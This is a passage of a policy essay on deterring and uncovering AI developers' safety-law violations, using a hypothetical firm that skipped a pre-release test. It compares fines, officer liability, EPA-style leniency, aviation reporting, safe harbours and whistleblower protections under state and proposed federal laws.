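| New York, $4 million | 63% | Over 100% |
| California with the original cap, $20 million | 13% | Over 100% |
| EU, €15 million for Northmere and $1.5 billion for the larger developer | About 15% | 9% |

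Where the figure is over 100%, the fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. The $130 million gain may be an overestimate, since revenue isn't profit and some customers would just buy two weeks later. But even a tenth of it would be more than three times New York's total. The caps apply to each violation, so a court could add several fines together, but a California court would have to find 130 violations to match the larger developer's gain.

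A state could fix this by setting the cap as a share of revenue or by letting courts take away whatever the developer gained. Either change would also give developers more reason to conceal violations, so larger fines need to come with better checks.

A company may lose market value on top of its fine, but this seems to depend on who was harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much in reputation as in legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by roughly the amount of their legal penalties, with little extra loss from damaged reputation. Investors have reason to distrust a company that lied to them, whereas pollution mostly hurts other people. A skipped weapons test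 also mostly endangers other people, so investors might ignore it. They might react more strongly if Northmere had also lied about the test to them or to its customers.

### The conviction of Uber's security chief

None of the three state laws fines an individual for a false safety statement. Officers can still be prosecuted under older federal laws, as Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, was. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's security after a breach in 2014, and Sullivan testified to it under oath in November 2016. Ten days later, hackers told him that they had stolen more of Uber's data, which included records of 57 million users and drivers.

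Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber kept negotiating a settlement with the FTC without mentioning the new breach. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

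An AI safety chief could end up in a similar position now that the FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. The threat of a criminal record is much harder to dismiss as a business cost than $1 million of the company's money. That threat gives an officer a reason to tell the lawyers everything, put her objections in writing and refuse to go along with a cover-up.

It may also give her a reason not to find out. Concealing a felony is a crime only for someone who knows about the felony, so an officer whom nobody told is safe. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but under the Supreme Court's demanding test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the person must believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Northmere's chief executive, who heard that testing was "basically done" and asked nothing more, probably wouldn't count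 as knowing under that test.

American food law removes this advantage. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended any wrong, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and hadn't done so. He was fined $250. A rule like this would give Northmere's chief executive a reason to ask for the test log. But prison would be harsh for someone who didn't know, and the risk of it might deter able people from taking the job. A modest personal fine for failing to check seems better, with criminal penalties kept for deliberate concealment.

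### Leniency from the Environmental Protection Agency

Prosecutors were much more lenient with Uber than with Sullivan. In 2022 they agreed not to charge the company, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach. Companies can't count on such discretion, so some regulators publish their terms for leniency in advance.

The EPA has done so since 1995 under its Audit Policy. A company that meets all nine conditions doesn't pay the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. If it meets all of them except systematic discovery, that part is cut by 75%. The EPA also generally won't recommend criminal charges, but it can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. The table applies the conditions to Northmere as if AI regulators had adopted them.

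| EPA condition | Would Northmere meet it? |
|---|---|
| The company found the violation through an audit or compliance system | No, since staff knew about it from the start |
| No law required the monitoring that revealed it | Perhaps |
| The company disclosed it in writing within 21 days of discovery | No |
| It did so before the government or another outsider would probably have found it | Yes, if nobody has talked |
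| It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days | Perhaps, by testing the released model now |
| It took steps to prevent a repeat | Yes, with a release checklist |
| It had no similar recent violation | Yes, if this was the first |
| The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger | Yes, if the model passes |
| It cooperated with the agency | Yes, if it chose to |

The 21-day period begins when anyone at the company has good reason to think there was a violation. At Northmere it began last spring, when the head of safety found out, so the chief executive is too late. This rule rewards companies whose staff report bad news upwards quickly, but it offers nothing to an honest officer who hears it late. If the period began only when a senior officer found out, companies would have a reason to keep their officers uninformed. The EPA can give new owners of a business a fresh chance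 to disclose old violations, which partly solves this problem. An AI regulator could do the same for a new chief executive.

California, New York and Illinois have not published any promise of lower penalties for developers that confess, though an attorney general can choose not to sue.

### Whether companies that confessed improved

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that reported their own violations to the EPA were really policing themselves. They found these companies went on to comply better and had a better environmental record. Regulators had also started inspecting them less often, which the results suggest was reasonable. But the companies chose to come forward, so part of the improvement may reflect managers who had already decided to clean up.

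An earlier paper by the same researchers suggests that this depends on continued pressure. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked which of those that promised to police themselves actually did. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

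These findings limit how much money a regulator can save by trusting companies that confess. It can inspect them somewhat less often, but if it stops inspecting altogether, it removes one of the conditions under which the companies' promises worked. The companies with the worst records most need to improve, but they are also the least likely to keep their word. California has no routine inspections of AI developers, so leniency there would lack the surveillance that supported it at the EPA.

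### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, but their warning never reached TWA. The American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings.

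Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names from the reports. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

An AI version could collect near-misses that the state laws leave out. It would probably work best for individual engineers, as aviation's does for pilots. Northmere's engineers could report that release pressure had led them to skip a test, and other developers could learn from the report. But the protection wouldn't extend to Northmere, because the company skipped the test knowingly. The reports also wouldn't show how common skipped tests are, because reporting is voluntary.

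Kolt and colleagues propose a different incentive, in which developers would receive rivals' safety information only if they contributed their own. Governments would get everything, while rivals and independent experts would see incidents, near-misses and safeguards but not commercially sensitive details of how a developer builds its models. This would cost the state very little, but it would have the least influence on a developer that is far ahead and expects to learn little from rivals. A developer could also contribute trivial incidents and withhold the serious ones.

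### Safe harbours and cheap licences

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Some proposed safe harbours for AI reward good conduct or openness. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given a defence in some injury lawsuits to developers certified by state-approved private bodies. The federal RISE Act, introduced the same year, would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers published enough about how those systems work. Neither bill is designed mainly to get developers to admit breaking a rule.

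A safe harbour for confessions would have to limit how other people can use an honest admission against the company, as happened to companies that admitted weak accounting controls. A 2005 law covering American hospitals is a useful example. Reports about medical errors that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organisations generally can't be used in lawsuits, but the patient's records can. Under a similar rule, Northmere's report to the regulator would be confidential, but someone harmed by its AI model could still obtain the test logs and question the engineers. Victims would lose very little, because the report might never have existed without the safe harbour.

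The main objection to leniency is that a company can break the rules deliberately, then confess to reduce its penalty. Northmere could skip the test, release the model, confess within 21 days and run the test afterwards. The EPA's power to take back the gain is meant to prevent this. If Northmere gained $2.5 million and the regulator took all of it, Northmere would not profit from the violation. But a regulator can calculate what a factory saved by not buying a filter much more easily than what a developer gained by releasing a model before its rivals. If the regulator put Northmere's gain at only $1 million, Northmere would keep the other $1.5 million.

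California's cap creates the same problem even without leniency, since Northmere could pay the full $1 million for the missed test and still keep $1.5 million. A regulator should therefore limit leniency to lapses that nobody planned, refuse it for repeat violations, and require the developer to stop offering the model until it has done the missing work. Suspending the model would be costly enough to deter a planned violation but would also deter some confessions, so the regulator might let a developer keep the model available with extra safeguards during a short test.

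### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group found most of them. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also found more than the SEC did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person reported having been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties after coming forward.

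Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health companies do a lot of business with the government. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of what it recovers. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

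Later studies deal with this better. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used differences in how generously federal appeals courts interpreted the False Claims Act. With stronger financial incentives, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them. This suggests the additional cases were not mostly frivolous. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimated that whistleblower cases which recovered $1.9 billion for Medicare saved it nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud.

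The SEC has run its own programme since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected when they exceed $1 million. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws, and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22%.

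Rewards also attract poor tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than half of them. An AI regulator would need staff who can tell a serious technical warning from a grievance. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers also stand to gain from these programmes. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by one such firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, credits tips with around 70% of the money that the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. That figure doesn't show how much the government would have recovered without the tips.

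### What AI employees can safely report

The California and Illinois AI laws have whistleblower clauses. The New York State Senate's text has none, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law. In Congress, the main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Proposed federal Act |
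|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and independent contractors, under the general law | Same as California | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the AI law | A violation of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Same as California | A substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security, or certain violations of federal law |
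| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities or managers who can act | A public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Same as California, plus the state emergency agency | Managers, regulators or Congress |
| Can the employee sue over retaliation? | Yes, and recover legal fees | Yes | Not under the AI law | Yes |
| Is there a reward? | No | No | No | No |

California's clause has some strong features, according to the text published by AGORA. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass reports to directors every quarter. From January 2027, the Attorney General will publish an annual anonymised summary of employees' reports,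 which may give the first evidence of whether anyone uses the clause.

Illinois copied most of the duties but not the enforcement. The Illinois General Assembly's Act doesn't list retaliation among the violations that lead to a fine, and it bars private lawsuits over violations. An employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which lets her sue.

Both clauses cover few people. Northmere's head of safety would qualify, but an engineer who only ran the two extra weeks of training might not. California's legislators also removed contractors from their clause. The engineer could still safely report the missed test to the government, because California's general law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, and breaking a published framework violates SB 53. A vaguer framework could remove that protection. If Northmere had promised only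 to test "at an appropriate stage", there might be no violation for the engineer to report or for the state to penalize.

The proposed federal Act would help in such cases because it covers serious dangers that break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the Act's standard is also much broader than California's, which covers only dangers that meet the state law's definition of catastrophic risk. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an almost identical version of the Act in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower protections, but it would restrict state regulation for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

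Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill could still fail to protect evaluators whom a developer hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. An employee who reported only that Northmere had broken SB 53 might therefore get no federal protection.

Owning shares in the company may deter AI employees from speaking out more than the fear of dismissal does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to state that taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation. Even without such threats, an employee with valuable shares loses money if a scandal lowers the share price. *Rank and File Employees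 and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those granting more options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

A reward could offset this loss, but the federal AI bill doesn't offer one. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees may still use the SEC's programme if a company breaks securities law, for example by misleading investors about its technology. A bill introduced in October 2026 would add incentives for people who report to the FTC, which has no comprehensive award programme, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). This bill may be the most useful current proposal for attestations, because the FTC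 can already act against deceptive statements about safety.

### Combining the three

The risk that insiders will report can make leniency work even where fines are small. In California, lying about the missed test would raise the penalty at stake from $1 million to $2 million, so admitting it is cheaper once the chance of exposure passes 50%. If six people know and each decides independently whether to talk, exposure becomes that likely when each has about an 11% chance of talking. If only two people know, each would need a 29% chance. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers could therefore persuade Northmere to confess, although neither fine would have deterred it from skipping the test.

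The EPA refuses leniency if an employee has already reported the violation, so a company that suspects someone will report it has reason to confess first. An employee who warns her manager before going to the regulator could therefore lose her reward if the company then confesses. The SEC protects such employees by treating anyone who reports internally, and then to the SEC within 120 days, as having reported on the date of the internal report. The employee can still earn a reward based on what the company discloses. An AI law could copy this rule so that employees have less reason to bypass their managers.

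Small fines undermine both leniency and rewards. A 75% discount on $1 million saves Northmere $750,000, which may not cover the legal fees and bad publicity that come with a confession. A whistleblower who received 30% of California's $2 million would get $600,000, less than a third of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Under the SEC's rules, a single maximum fine in California wouldn't qualify for a reward, because it doesn't exceed $1 million. A state that wants to keep its fines low could pay fixed rewards from the fees it charges developers.

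Large fines without leniency give a developer that has already broken the rule more reason to hide it. Full immunity for companies that confess would weaken the rewards for employees who report violations, because there would be no fine from which to pay them. It would be better to reduce the fine when a company confesses, but still collect enough to take back what the company gained from the violation and pay the employee who reported it.

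Personal liability can also deter the people most likely to know about a violation from reporting it. If Northmere's engineers could be prosecuted for their part in the release, they would incriminate themselves by reporting it. Prosecutors in the Uber case gave immunity to a company lawyer who had worked on the cover-up, and he testified against Sullivan. An AI law could promise similar protection in advance to junior staff who report, while leaving the officers who ordered the concealment liable. Those officers would then have a reason to tell fewer people about the next lapse, so the law should also require the developer to keep its test logs where an inspector can find them.
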